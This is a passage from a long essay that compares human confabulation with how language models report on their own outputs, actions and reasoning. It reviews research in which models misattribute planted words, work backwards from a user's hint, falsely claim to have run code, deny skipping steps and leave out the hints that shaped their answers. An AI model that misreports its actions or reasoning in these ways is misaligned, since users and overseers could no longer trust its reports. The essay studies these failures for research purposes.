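Chat software labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's, so a model's context window contains the source labels that Johnson and Raye said human memory lacks. As long as the conversation fits in the window, the model could check these labels to tell who said what.

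In the Avianca case, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. The name was in the conversation only because ChatGPT had produced it, so its appearance there was no evidence that the case existed. A model that does not distinguish its own earlier text from information supplied by the user could treat it as evidence anyway, although something else may have caused ChatGPT to say yes.

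*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models keep track of who said what, using a task adapted from research on people. In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second one. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to come up with the second. It then had to say whether the second word had been given to it or was its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

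The researchers used six open models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), a second version of each that Google had trained to run at lower numerical precision, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. In one experiment, the models judged each word either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six recognised their own words every time.

A model that labels every word as its own will score 100 per cent on the words it produced, so a perfect score there does not show that it can tell the two sources apart. When the task was spread over several turns, Gemma 3 12B correctly identified only 48 per cent of the supplied words, and so labelled about half of them as its own. Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified 94 per cent of the supplied words in a single reply and 100 per cent over several turns.

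Some errors with supplied words began before the model judged their source, when it wrote a different word from the one it was meant to copy. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. In the single-reply version, Gemma 3 12B did this with 63 per cent of supplied words. If a model has replaced the user's word with another, "my own" is arguably the right answer, although the study counted it as wrong. But miscopying doesn't explain all the errors. In the version with several turns, Gemma 3 12B miscopied only 10 per cent of the words, yet it correctly attributed just 54 per cent of those it copied correctly.

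### After a delay

In the second experiment, the model went through all the word pairs before answering the questions about source. A run had either 10 pairs followed by 10 questions or 20 followed by 20. In half the runs, the model was told after each response whether it had been right. Each model completed 200 runs in each condition, for a total of 72,000 judgements across all models.

| | Supplied words right | Own words right | Average of the two |
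|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, no feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Delay, with feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, models correctly identified the source of 76 per cent of the supplied words but only 38 per cent of their own. Models that had simply lost track of their own words would have scored 50 per cent on them by guessing, so these models must have been inclined to answer "supplied".

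Signal detection theory separates this kind of bias from the ability to tell two things apart. The measure of ability is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of the model's own words that it correctly claims, and F is the share of supplied words that it wrongly claims. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. If a model claims its own words no more often than supplied ones, d′ is 0, whatever its bias. For the averages without feedback, H is 0.385 and F is 1 − 0.763 = 0.237, so:

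d′ ≈ −0.29 − (−0.72) = 0.43

The average d′ of 0.43 is low, given that a model with a d′ of 2 and no bias would be right about 84 per cent of the time. Most of the models scored close to 0, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.01 in the shorter runs and 1.62 in the longer ones. The lower-precision version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs, as it would if it always answered "supplied".

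Ranjan and colleagues see the advantage for supplied words as consistent with Johnson and Raye's account, in which perceived items carry richer detail. They also note that people make the same kind of error on similar word pairs, mistaking words they imagined for words they saw. But if most of the models could not tell the two kinds of word apart, they were not using richer detail in either. A preference for one answer is enough to produce the pattern. The researchers varied the order of the answer options, so order does not explain the preference.

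### What feedback changed

Feedback made the two scores almost equal but hardly changed the average in the last column. Across all six models, feedback mainly removed the bias towards "supplied" and did not make the models better at telling the sources apart.

Individual models reacted very differently. Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly in the shorter runs, from a d′ of 2.01 to 2.28, but its confidence became misleading. Its confidence scored 0.34 at separating correct judgements from incorrect ones, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. This is partly because its confidence differed between its own words and supplied ones. Among supplied words alone, its confidence became more informative with feedback.

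Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95 in the shorter runs, which means it systematically gave the wrong source. Guessing would produce a d′ near zero, so the model must have had some information about which words were its own and matched it to the wrong answers. A plain accuracy score would not distinguish this fault from losing the information.

Feedback also multiplied the odds of a miscopied word by 3.7. The format may partly explain this. Each verdict came at the start of the next trial's message and covered three things, including whether the previous rating was in the permitted range, so the models had a lot of extra text to process.

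These results come from only six models, four of which are versions of Gemma 3 and none of which was at the frontier in 2026. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that performance depends on the size of the part of a model used for each token rather than the model's total size. Their evidence is that Llama 4, the largest of the six, uses only part of its network at a time and did no better than smaller models on several measures. One such model is too few to support that conclusion. The researchers also used only related word pairs, one form of feedback, and a setting that always picks the most likely token.

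The length of the context window could matter more than any of these. The researchers ran the models with a program called Ollama and kept its default context length, which has often been far shorter than the model can handle. Text that doesn't fit is left out of the model's input. If that happened in the longer conversations, the models were answering questions about words that were no longer in their input, which would be amnesia rather than a failure of source monitoring. Llama 3.3 70B's good scores suggest that the text usually did fit, at least for that model. Anyone repeating the study should record the length of each conversation and check that the model can still repeat the word pairs.

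### A word placed in the model's mouth

Ranjan's experiments do not show what a model relies on when it attributes a word to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment, first published in 2025, that investigated this by changing a model's internal activity.

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", instead of letting the model answer. Developers call this prefilling. In the next message, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

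Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change. To find a pattern of activity that stood for bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activity after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after the same request about other words:

bread pattern = activity("bread") − average activity(other words)

Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity while it processed the original sentence, before the inserted word. The model then tended to claim it had meant to say "bread". It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, although in this example it then described that reason as too odd and backed away from it.

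Lindsey tried this with 50 combinations of sentence and word. Adding the pattern for a random word did not have the same effect, so the result depended on the pattern matching the inserted word. Adding the bread pattern after the inserted word, during the question about whether it was an accident, did not work either, so the model's answer depended on its activity before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most of the other models. In Opus 4.1, it was largest when Lindsey added the pattern slightly more than halfway through the layers.

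This is close to what source-monitoring theory would predict. The model disowned the word in the unaltered conversation, even though the turn was marked as its own, so it must have inferred the source from other evidence. Planting that evidence changed the inference. The model accepted "bread" as its own word because the earlier activity was what one would expect if it had been about to say it, much as people can mistake a vividly imagined event for a real one because it has the qualities of a perceived event.

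Lindsey calls that earlier activity an intention, but a simpler possibility is that the added pattern made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" became a sensible reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence accurately, but a model could do that using information from its early layers while its later layers treated the sentence as related to bread. On both readings the model compares the word with stored activity, but that activity is a record of what the model was going to say only on Lindsey's reading.

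### Has anyone repeated the result?

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, though it shares an author with the original. G. and Lindsey gave an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, a vague request, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and sometimes started its reply with "Haggis is". They had the model finish the reply, then asked it whether someone else had started it.

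They then replaced the activity the model had stored for the vague request with activity from a specific one, "Describe haggis", leaving the written conversation unchanged. For five topics on which the model had reliably detected the inserted opening, its probability of reporting one had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, it fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The researchers also swapped in the activity from the haggis request when the model had chosen its own food, and it then wrongly reported that someone else had begun its answer. They induced this error for all eight topics they tried, though the swap had to come at the right time for each.

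The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, as long as it was made before the verdict. So the model makes the comparison when it has to report, rather than storing a verdict while answering. This is good causal evidence, but it doesn't settle what the stored activity represents. Activity from "Describe haggis" contains the request, so the model may only be checking that an answer about haggis fits that request. To show that the model uses an intention, researchers would have to change its planned topic without changing the apparent request.

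G. and Lindsey also found a less explicit kind of self-recognition. Each of five models was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show this difference. This recognition seems to depend partly on how surprising each token is to the model. But when the researchers transferred only the part of the stored activity related to surprise and uncertainty, the model's stated verdict did not change, so the two kinds of recognition use different mechanisms.

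Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied several more recent models and found that some can partly distinguish their own turns from inserted ones. These models rely heavily on surface clues such as style and formatting, and their output seldom mentions the difference unless someone asks. Using such clues also fits Johnson's theory, since it means inferring the source from the qualities of the text.

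Most other follow-up work concerns a different experiment in Lindsey's paper. Lindsey added a pattern such as the one for bread and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Opus 4.1 reported one and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it never reported one when nothing had been injected. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found the same 20 per cent success rate in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but performance collapsed when the wording of the question changed slightly. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no successes in 400 trials with that far larger model. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters hardly ever reported an injection by default, but did so 40 per cent of the time after reading a document that explained how it might be able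 to.

Researchers also disagree about what a successful report shows. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that open models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it, and then guess a common word. *Introspection or entropy?*, another LessWrong post, tested 14 open models and traced the effect to how confident a model already was in its yes-or-no answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own states or only react to an irregularity.

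These doubts do not apply directly to the inserted-word experiment, because the model never has to name a hidden concept and the added pattern must match a particular word. They are still a reason for caution, since the result rests on one style of prompt and, so far, on work by one researcher and a co-author.

### Labels against plausibility

The best question for interpretability researchers to take from the clinical theory concerns one of the three meanings of "source", whether the model or the user wrote a word. When a model attributes a word to itself, does it use the marker that labels each turn, or infer the source from how well the word matches what it would have generated?

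A simplified version of Ranjan's task could separate the two. Researchers would first record which partner a model is most likely to choose for each word. If "bread" usually leads to "butter", the user would supply "butter" in some conversations and an unlikely word, such as "ladder", in others. The model would not repeat the supplied word, so the word would appear only in the user's turn. In a third set of conversations, the model would choose the partner itself. After a delay, the researchers would ask the model who had chosen the partner.

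If a model reads the markers, it should be equally accurate for "butter" and "ladder". If it instead infers the source, it should claim "butter" as its own more often, because that is the word it would have said. Source-monitoring theory predicts this error, but overall accuracy would not reveal it. Researchers should separate which words the model claims from how readily it says "mine" in general, as d′ does.

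The next step would be to intervene. Blocking attention to the markers should impair the judgements of a model that reads them, while changing the stored activity that predicted "butter" should affect the judgements of a model that relies on inference. Either model should still be able to say which word went with "bread". If it could not, the intervention would have caused something more like amnesia than a failure of source monitoring.

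None of this would yet explain fabrication. When ChatGPT invented *Varghese*, there was no earlier statement to attribute to the wrong speaker. Source monitoring could at most explain how much weight the model gives the invention once it is in the conversation. Researchers could test this by putting the same false case name in either the user's turn or the model's, asking the model whether the case is real, and checking whether interventions that change which speaker it attributes the name to also change its answer.

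## Invented reasons and invented actions

When a Claude model accepted the planted word "bread" as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. An invented reason is a different kind of mistake from a false memory. C falsely reported an event when he said he had recently married. But people with normal memory can remember what they did a minute ago and still be wrong about why they did it.

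Language models both misdescribe how they reached an answer and report actions they never took, such as running a program.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, a picture on the person's left reaches only the right hemisphere, and one on the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech. Neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) describes a test that he and Joseph LeDoux had carried out almost 20 years earlier.

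Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a bird's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowstorm to the right, then asked the patient to point to the best match among several other pictures. The right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and the left hand pointed to a shovel. They asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The hemisphere that could speak had not seen the snow, but the patient replied straight away that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

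Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for order and reasons. As further evidence he cites a guessing game, in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80 per cent of the time and at the bottom otherwise, in random order. Someone who always guessed "top" would be right 80 per cent of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68 per cent of the time, which is the score they would get by guessing "top" on a random 80 per cent of turns:

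0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The right hemisphere, like a rat, settles on "top".

Gazzaniga also links the interpreter to false memories. When other researchers tested split-brain patients' memory of new information, the left hemisphere produced many false reports and the right hemisphere did not. This finding is a weak basis for explaining clinical confabulation, because patients who act on their confabulations do not consistently have damage on the same side of the brain.

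The evidence for the interpreter itself is also limited. The shovel answer came from one patient, P.S., and most people's right hemispheres have too little language to answer a question about reasons.

Gazzaniga gives an example of how output can mislead researchers about what produced it. He and Alan Kingstone flashed "bow" to one of a patient's hemispheres and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. Each hemisphere had drawn its own word, though the picture looked as if the brain had combined them. The difference became clear when they flashed "sky" and "scraper" and the patient drew a sky above a scraper, not a tall building.

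### Stockings and faces

People with intact brains also give reasons that cannot be right. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a series of small studies in which they varied something that might influence people's behaviour, then asked people about its effect. In one, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

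In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The researchers expected that learning "ocean–moon" would make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the learned words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or they liked the box.

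Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what influences people, so an observer would offer much the same explanation. They admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their studies therefore show that people can be badly mistaken about their reasons, but not how often this happens.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about self-knowledge confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately report comparing the feel of each pair of stockings without knowing that their position had biased the comparison. This objection fairly limits what Nisbett and Wilson showed. But the stockings were identical, so no pair can have been chosen for its superior quality, and at least some of the stated reasons were false.

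In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) altered the outcome of the choice itself. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants spotted only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent when swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards are included. Swaps between faces that looked less alike were no easier to spot. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

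People explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and certainty as their real ones. Some cited a feature that only the swapped face had, so they must have invented that reason. Others cited a feature of the face they had originally picked, for example praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different, solemn woman. These people were reporting something true about their original choice, even though they had not noticed the swap.

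*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* concluded that forgetting the original choice is not enough to explain choice blindness. The study's 88 participants detected 107 of 264 altered ratings (40.5 per cent). Detection evidently depends a good deal on the task.

People may also notice more swaps than they mention. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people in total and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them. Some participants also said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them.

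Grassi and colleagues overstate their case when they call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps and keep quiet. Pupils might widen without the person becoming aware of a mismatch, and people who have just learned about a trick may overestimate how much of it they noticed. But if the researchers are even partly right, some people in these experiments knew their reasons were untrue and gave them to avoid an awkward moment, so they were not confabulating in the clinical sense.

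### One category or several?

The philosopher William Hirstein argues for a single broad category. In his book *Brain Fiction* (2005), a person confabulates if they confidently claim something they believe on poor grounds, and they don't know the grounds are poor but should. This definition covers C's recent marriage, the shovel for the chicken shed, and patients who insist that they have just moved a paralysed arm. Hirstein also thinks that in each case the brain produces a false thought and a process that should have rejected it fails.

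Many clinicians prefer to reserve the word "confabulation" for false memories, with good reason. Split-brain patients have had the connection between their hemispheres cut, whereas patients who act on false memories have damage in the orbitofrontal cortex or areas connected to it. The patient with the shovel was not disoriented and did not act on his explanation by looking for a chicken shed. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no brain damage. An account such as Schnider's, in which patients cannot sense that a memory is out of date, does not explain why someone prefers the stockings on the right.

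The two kinds of error can occur together, as in Henry's story about his adopted children. Researchers who study language models should still distinguish them, because checking each kind requires different evidence. Researchers can check a report of an event against a record of what happened, but to check an explanation they need to know what caused the behaviour, which a record of the conversation may not reveal.

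### How a model adds, and how it describes adding

Lindsey and colleagues compared several of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations with its internal activity. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Combining "about 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

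When a user asked how it had got 95, the model described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This description is partly right, because the model does use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But the model left out the rough estimate, and the paths the researchers traced do not include carrying.

The researchers also tested the last-digit feature's causal role in a different task. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

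Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add when training adjusted its weights to produce correct sums, so the two skills need not be connected. Nisbett and Wilson similarly concluded that people base their explanations on common theories rather than on observing their own mental processes.

The researchers also gave the model problems that required it to write out its steps. In two of them, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly.

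| Problem | What the model wrote | What the researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64, with a user's suggested final answer | A correct calculation | It worked out the square root of 64, and changing the user's suggestion did not change its final answer |
| The cosine of 23,423 | A value that it said came from a calculator | No sign of a calculation, so apparently a guess |
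| The cosine of 23,423 multiplied by 5, with a user's suggested final answer of 4 | Steps that led to 4 | It divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then gave 0.8 as the cosine |

The model had no calculator, and the researchers classify its claim to have used one as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. In the last row, the cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so the model's 0.8 was close but did not come from computing the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for the suggested 4 or for dividing by 5, the model's answer moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model's steps led to the new number. This is strong evidence that the model worked backwards from the user's suggestion to produce its written steps.

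Like Nisbett and Wilson, Lindsey and colleagues chose cases where they already had a clear guess about the result, and they describe the hinted problem as somewhat artificial. Their tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model and gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It could also have missed some calculation behind the guessed cosine, and it does not reveal why the model used the hint. The examples show that a model's explanation can be false, but not how often.

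### The laptop that o3 did not have

A model that says it used a calculator is reporting an action as well as giving an explanation. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), by the research lab Transluce, describes many more such reports. Transluce tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out hidden reasoning before it replies. The model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests.

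In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. The model supplied a number and said it had used a Python program to generate and test it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake and said the real prime was lost. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models did.

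Transluce suggested several causes, including training that rewards correct answers without checking how the model reached them. Another applies only to reasoning models. The software removes the model's hidden reasoning from the context window after each reply, so when a user asks how the model found a number, it no longer has a record of what it did. It must then either say that it cannot tell or reconstruct a method from the remaining conversation.

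This is the closest that a language model comes to true amnesia, because a record of its own recent past existed and then disappeared before someone asked about it. A model that never learned a fact hasn't forgotten it, and a model whose training data ends in 2024 is only out of date.

But missing reasoning cannot explain everything that Transluce saw. When a model claims in its first reply to have run code, the reasoning for that reply is still in the context window. Halstead and Westover describe a similar case with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which they asked to factor numbers such as 6,340,427 (1,861 × 3,407). According to a summary of its reasoning, the model had skipped steps it had been told to carry out. It then assured the user that it had skipped none, even though it still had that reasoning. Halstead and Westover picked this example because it was unusually blatant, but they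 report that the prompt often produced the same assurance.

Clinical research suggests another reason for doubt, because severe amnesia does not by itself make patients confabulate, and many say they don't remember. If the model's lost reasoning is the equivalent of amnesia, something else must explain why it invents a laptop instead of saying it has no record of its earlier work.

Researchers could test the amnesia explanation with an open model, whose reasoning they can read and edit. They would collect conversations in which the model had a code tool and used it, and others in which it had no tool. They would then make three copies of each conversation, just before the user asks how the model got its answer:

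- one with the original reasoning put back;
- one with the reasoning removed, as in normal use;
- one with irrelevant reasoning of the same length in its place.

Researchers would also have to remove every other trace of the code tool from all the copies, since the model could use it as a clue. If missing reasoning causes the false claims, they should become much rarer only when the original reasoning is put back. The conversations in which the model did run code provide a second check. A model that has lost the record should also fail to report some of those runs, while one that has merely learned to sound thorough should err mostly by claiming too much. Researchers could distinguish these two cases with d′, as in Ranjan's experiments.

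### When models describe themselves correctly

Models can also describe themselves correctly. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without naming it in the training text. The models trained on risky gambles described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues, tested more detailed reports. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options, such as flats, according to randomly generated weights, so that quiet surroundings might count for more than natural light. The models never saw the weights written out, but could still report them with moderate accuracy. Training the models to report their weights improved their accuracy, including on choices that the training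 did not cover.

These reports are accurate, but they may not come from observing the decision. Fine-tuning could have changed the model's choices and its self-description separately, and the model would then report the right weight without using any information about how it had chosen. Similarly, a person who has often been told they are impatient can describe themselves correctly without noticing any moment of impatience.

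In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their features respond to and how changes to their internal activity would affect their output. A model generally explained its own workings better than a different model could, even a more capable one. This suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that other models lack, at least after training. G. and Lindsey's haggis experiment adds causal evidence that a model's reports about itself can depend on its internal activity.

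### How much written reasoning reveals

In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thinking more reliably when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. A model's written reasoning is closer to thinking aloud than its account of 36 + 59 was, and that reasoning can also influence the answer.

A model's written reasoning still often omits what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out for brevity. *Vestigial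 reasoning in RL*, a forum post that cites such findings, suggests that much of what these models write may not help them reach the answer, though it warns that parts of the argument could be wrong.

To look for false reasoning under more ordinary conditions, without planted hints, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models regularly answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave plausible arguments each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports such contradictions in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The test can catch only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so these figures probably underestimate the total amount of false reasoning.

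Written reasoning is much more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. The evaluation group METR repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with clues that took some work to decode. When a clue was too hard for a model to use without writing out the steps, its reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the clue. The cosine example is compatible with this, since a model can easily divide 4 by 5 without writing it down.

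### Checking a self-report against its cause

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on people suggest a control that researchers could use more often with models, which is to have an outsider explain the answer. If a second model that sees only the question and the answer can explain the answer equally well, the first model's explanation is no evidence that it has special access to its own processing. For example, almost any model would explain an answer to 36 + 59 by describing carrying the 1.

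Researchers could adapt choice blindness experiments by letting a model choose between two options, editing the conversation to show the option it rejected, and asking it to justify the choice. Many models would probably supply reasons, because the edited conversation is the only written record they have. The pupil study adds a measure of detection that does not depend on what the participant says, which AI researchers might not have included. For models, researchers could train a probe to tell edited choices from real ones and check whether it still detects the edit when the model defends the choice. If it does, they could amplify the signal to see whether the model starts to object. These tests would help to distinguish a model that has no information about the edit from one whose information doesn't affect its reply.

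None of this work is evidence that language models contain a separate interpreter. A model without one would give the same false account of 36 + 59 if it had learned to add and had also learned to imitate people explaining addition. To show that a model has an interpreter, researchers would have to find components that the model needs to explain its own answers, but not to produce those answers or to explain someone else's.

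## Treatments for patients and remedies for models

Persistent confabulation can make ordinary life impossible. A patient who keeps setting off for a job he no longer has needs constant supervision, and his family may spend much of the day arguing with him. Psychologists have only occasionally tried to treat the problem. Developers have put far more work into stopping models from fabricating, and some of their remedies look a lot like therapy, such as giving the model written records, rewarding it for saying when it doesn't know, or prompting it to reconsider its answer.

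### Nine sessions in Granada

The most detailed test of a treatment is *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a 2017 trial by Mónica Triviño and colleagues in Granada, Spain. All 20 patients acted on their confabulations and had confabulated for at least three months without improving. Half had suffered a stroke on the right side of the brain, and only three a ruptured aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery. The researchers excluded anyone with a history of alcohol abuse, which rules out most people with Korsakoff syndrome.

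Ten patients received the treatment at once and ten waited three weeks. The allocation was not random. At first the researchers assigned patients in order of referral, but some on the waiting list left hospital before their treatment began. After that, the researchers put patients from the city of Granada on the waiting list and treated patients from elsewhere straight away.

The treatment took nine sessions over three weeks, and each session had the same steps:

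1. The patient studied 12 items, such as words, pictures, news stories or photographs from their own life. In some sessions they also had to imagine things, such as an animal.
2. They recalled the items at once and again ten minutes later, first unaided and then with cues.
3. They reported whether they had seen, heard or imagined each item, and whether it came from them or from the therapist.
4. After each round of recall, the therapist went through the answers, pointed out every error and showed the original items again as proof.

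The therapist also told patients to think before answering and said that no answer was better than a guess. To measure the effect, the researchers gave three similar sessions before and after treatment, with new material and no feedback. The table shows the average totals.

| | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
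| Waiting list, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting list, after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Confabulations fell from 58 to 16 per cent of treated patients' answers. The patients on the waiting list got slightly worse, but the five who stayed for the treatment then improved to an average of 11 confabulations. Before treatment, all 15 treated patients had acted on their confabulations. Afterwards, 13 had stopped and the other two acted on them only occasionally. Their scores for learning and recalling word lists hardly changed, so they were still amnesic.

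This is a large effect for three weeks of treatment, but the trial had several weaknesses. The therapist who recorded the answers knew which group each patient was in. The waiting-list patients had no comparable time with a therapist, so attention or practice at this kind of test could explain part of the difference. The team also analysed the first 12 patients before recruiting the rest, and registered the trial only after seeing the results. At follow-up, three patients averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had 6 after 18 months, so the claim that the effect persisted beyond 18 months is based on one patient.

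Triviño and colleagues think that these patients can still check their memories but don't, and suspect that the problem starts with attention. When shown a picture of a table with a missing leg, almost all the patients overlooked the leg and complained that a vase or tablecloth was missing. Triviño later co-wrote a brain-imaging study on the subject, Colás-Blanco, Chica and colleagues (2023), *Impaired attention mechanisms in confabulating patients*. But the treatment combined attention, recall, source judgements and feedback, so we cannot tell from its success which of them mattered.

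### Who recovers anyway

Some patients stop confabulating without treatment, so treatment trials need a control group, such as patients on a waiting list. Seven of the eight patients in Schnider's long follow-up eventually stopped. In *Confabulation: What is associated with its rise and fall?*, Bajo, Fleminger and colleagues (2017) followed 24 patients for nine months and found that confabulation declined on average. It declined most in patients whose memory for their own lives and performance on executive tests also improved. Scores for temporal context confusion also fell, but they did not closely track the decline in confabulation, which is some evidence against Schnider's account.

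*A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2016) found much less recovery. It tested 13 patients twice, about a year apart. The group gave 471 confabulations the first time and 396 the second, a drop that was not statistically significant in such a small group. Patients confabulated again on 45 per cent of the same questions, usually with the same type of content. These patients were past the early stage of their illness, when recovery is most likely, so the studies do not really conflict.

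### Diaries, photographs and arguments

Therapists often give patients an outside record to check. *Content-specific confabulation* (Burgess and McNeil, 1999) describes a man who confabulated steadily for twelve weeks, but only about one part of his life. He then learned to check his beliefs against a diary, with prompts from his family. *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services* (Brooks, 2022) reports that he stopped acting on the confabulations and stopped quarrelling with his wife about them. It also describes a 24-year-old man whose psychologists taught him to investigate his own memories with a checklist, in the style of Sherlock Holmes.

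A diary doesn't help a patient who forgets to open it or doesn't believe the entries. Triviño and colleagues avoided diaries partly because patients who are unaware of their illness see no point in them. *Neuropsychiatric and Neuropsychological Aspects of Alcohol-Related Cognitive Disorders* cites an analysis of six studies in which memory aids for people with Korsakoff syndrome worked best when therapists set clear goals and spent enough time teaching each patient to use them.

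Therapists disagree about whether to confront patients. The Granada therapists challenged every error. Errorless learning instead prevents patients from guessing while they learn a task, because someone who can't remember being corrected may go on repeating the mistake. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* found only four studies of the method in Korsakoff patients, and their quality was mixed. In a later study that Brooks reviews, care-home staff used the method with Korsakoff patients and avoided confronting them. Provoked confabulations fell, but spontaneous ones did not.

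Both approaches may work, since the patients were different and the Granada therapists had proof to show them, which relatives seldom have. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes A.R., a 77-year-old woman who talked about journeys she had never made. When doctors asked why she had no photographs, she invented reasons.

The evidence for any treatment is thin. Brooks found 13 studies with 132 participants. Ten were case studies, none met every quality criterion, and none concerned dementia. *Interventions for confabulation* (Francis, MacCallum and Pierce, 2022) covers ten types of treatment in 11 mostly poor studies, and most of the treatments seemed to work. Because the treatments were so different, their apparent success is probably due in part to natural recovery and a reluctance to publish failures. There are no clinical guidelines, and 40 of the 44 clinicians Brooks surveyed thought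 more research on treatment would help them.

A larger repeat of the Granada trial may not show whether the treatment works, because it has no comparison group of untreated patients who confabulate. Its comparison groups are healthy people and brain-injured patients who don't confabulate, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of treatment from recovery that would have happened anyway. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neuropsychological Rehabilitation of Spontaneous Confabulation* lists the trial as completed, with 57 participants, but gives no results.

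### Giving a model the documents

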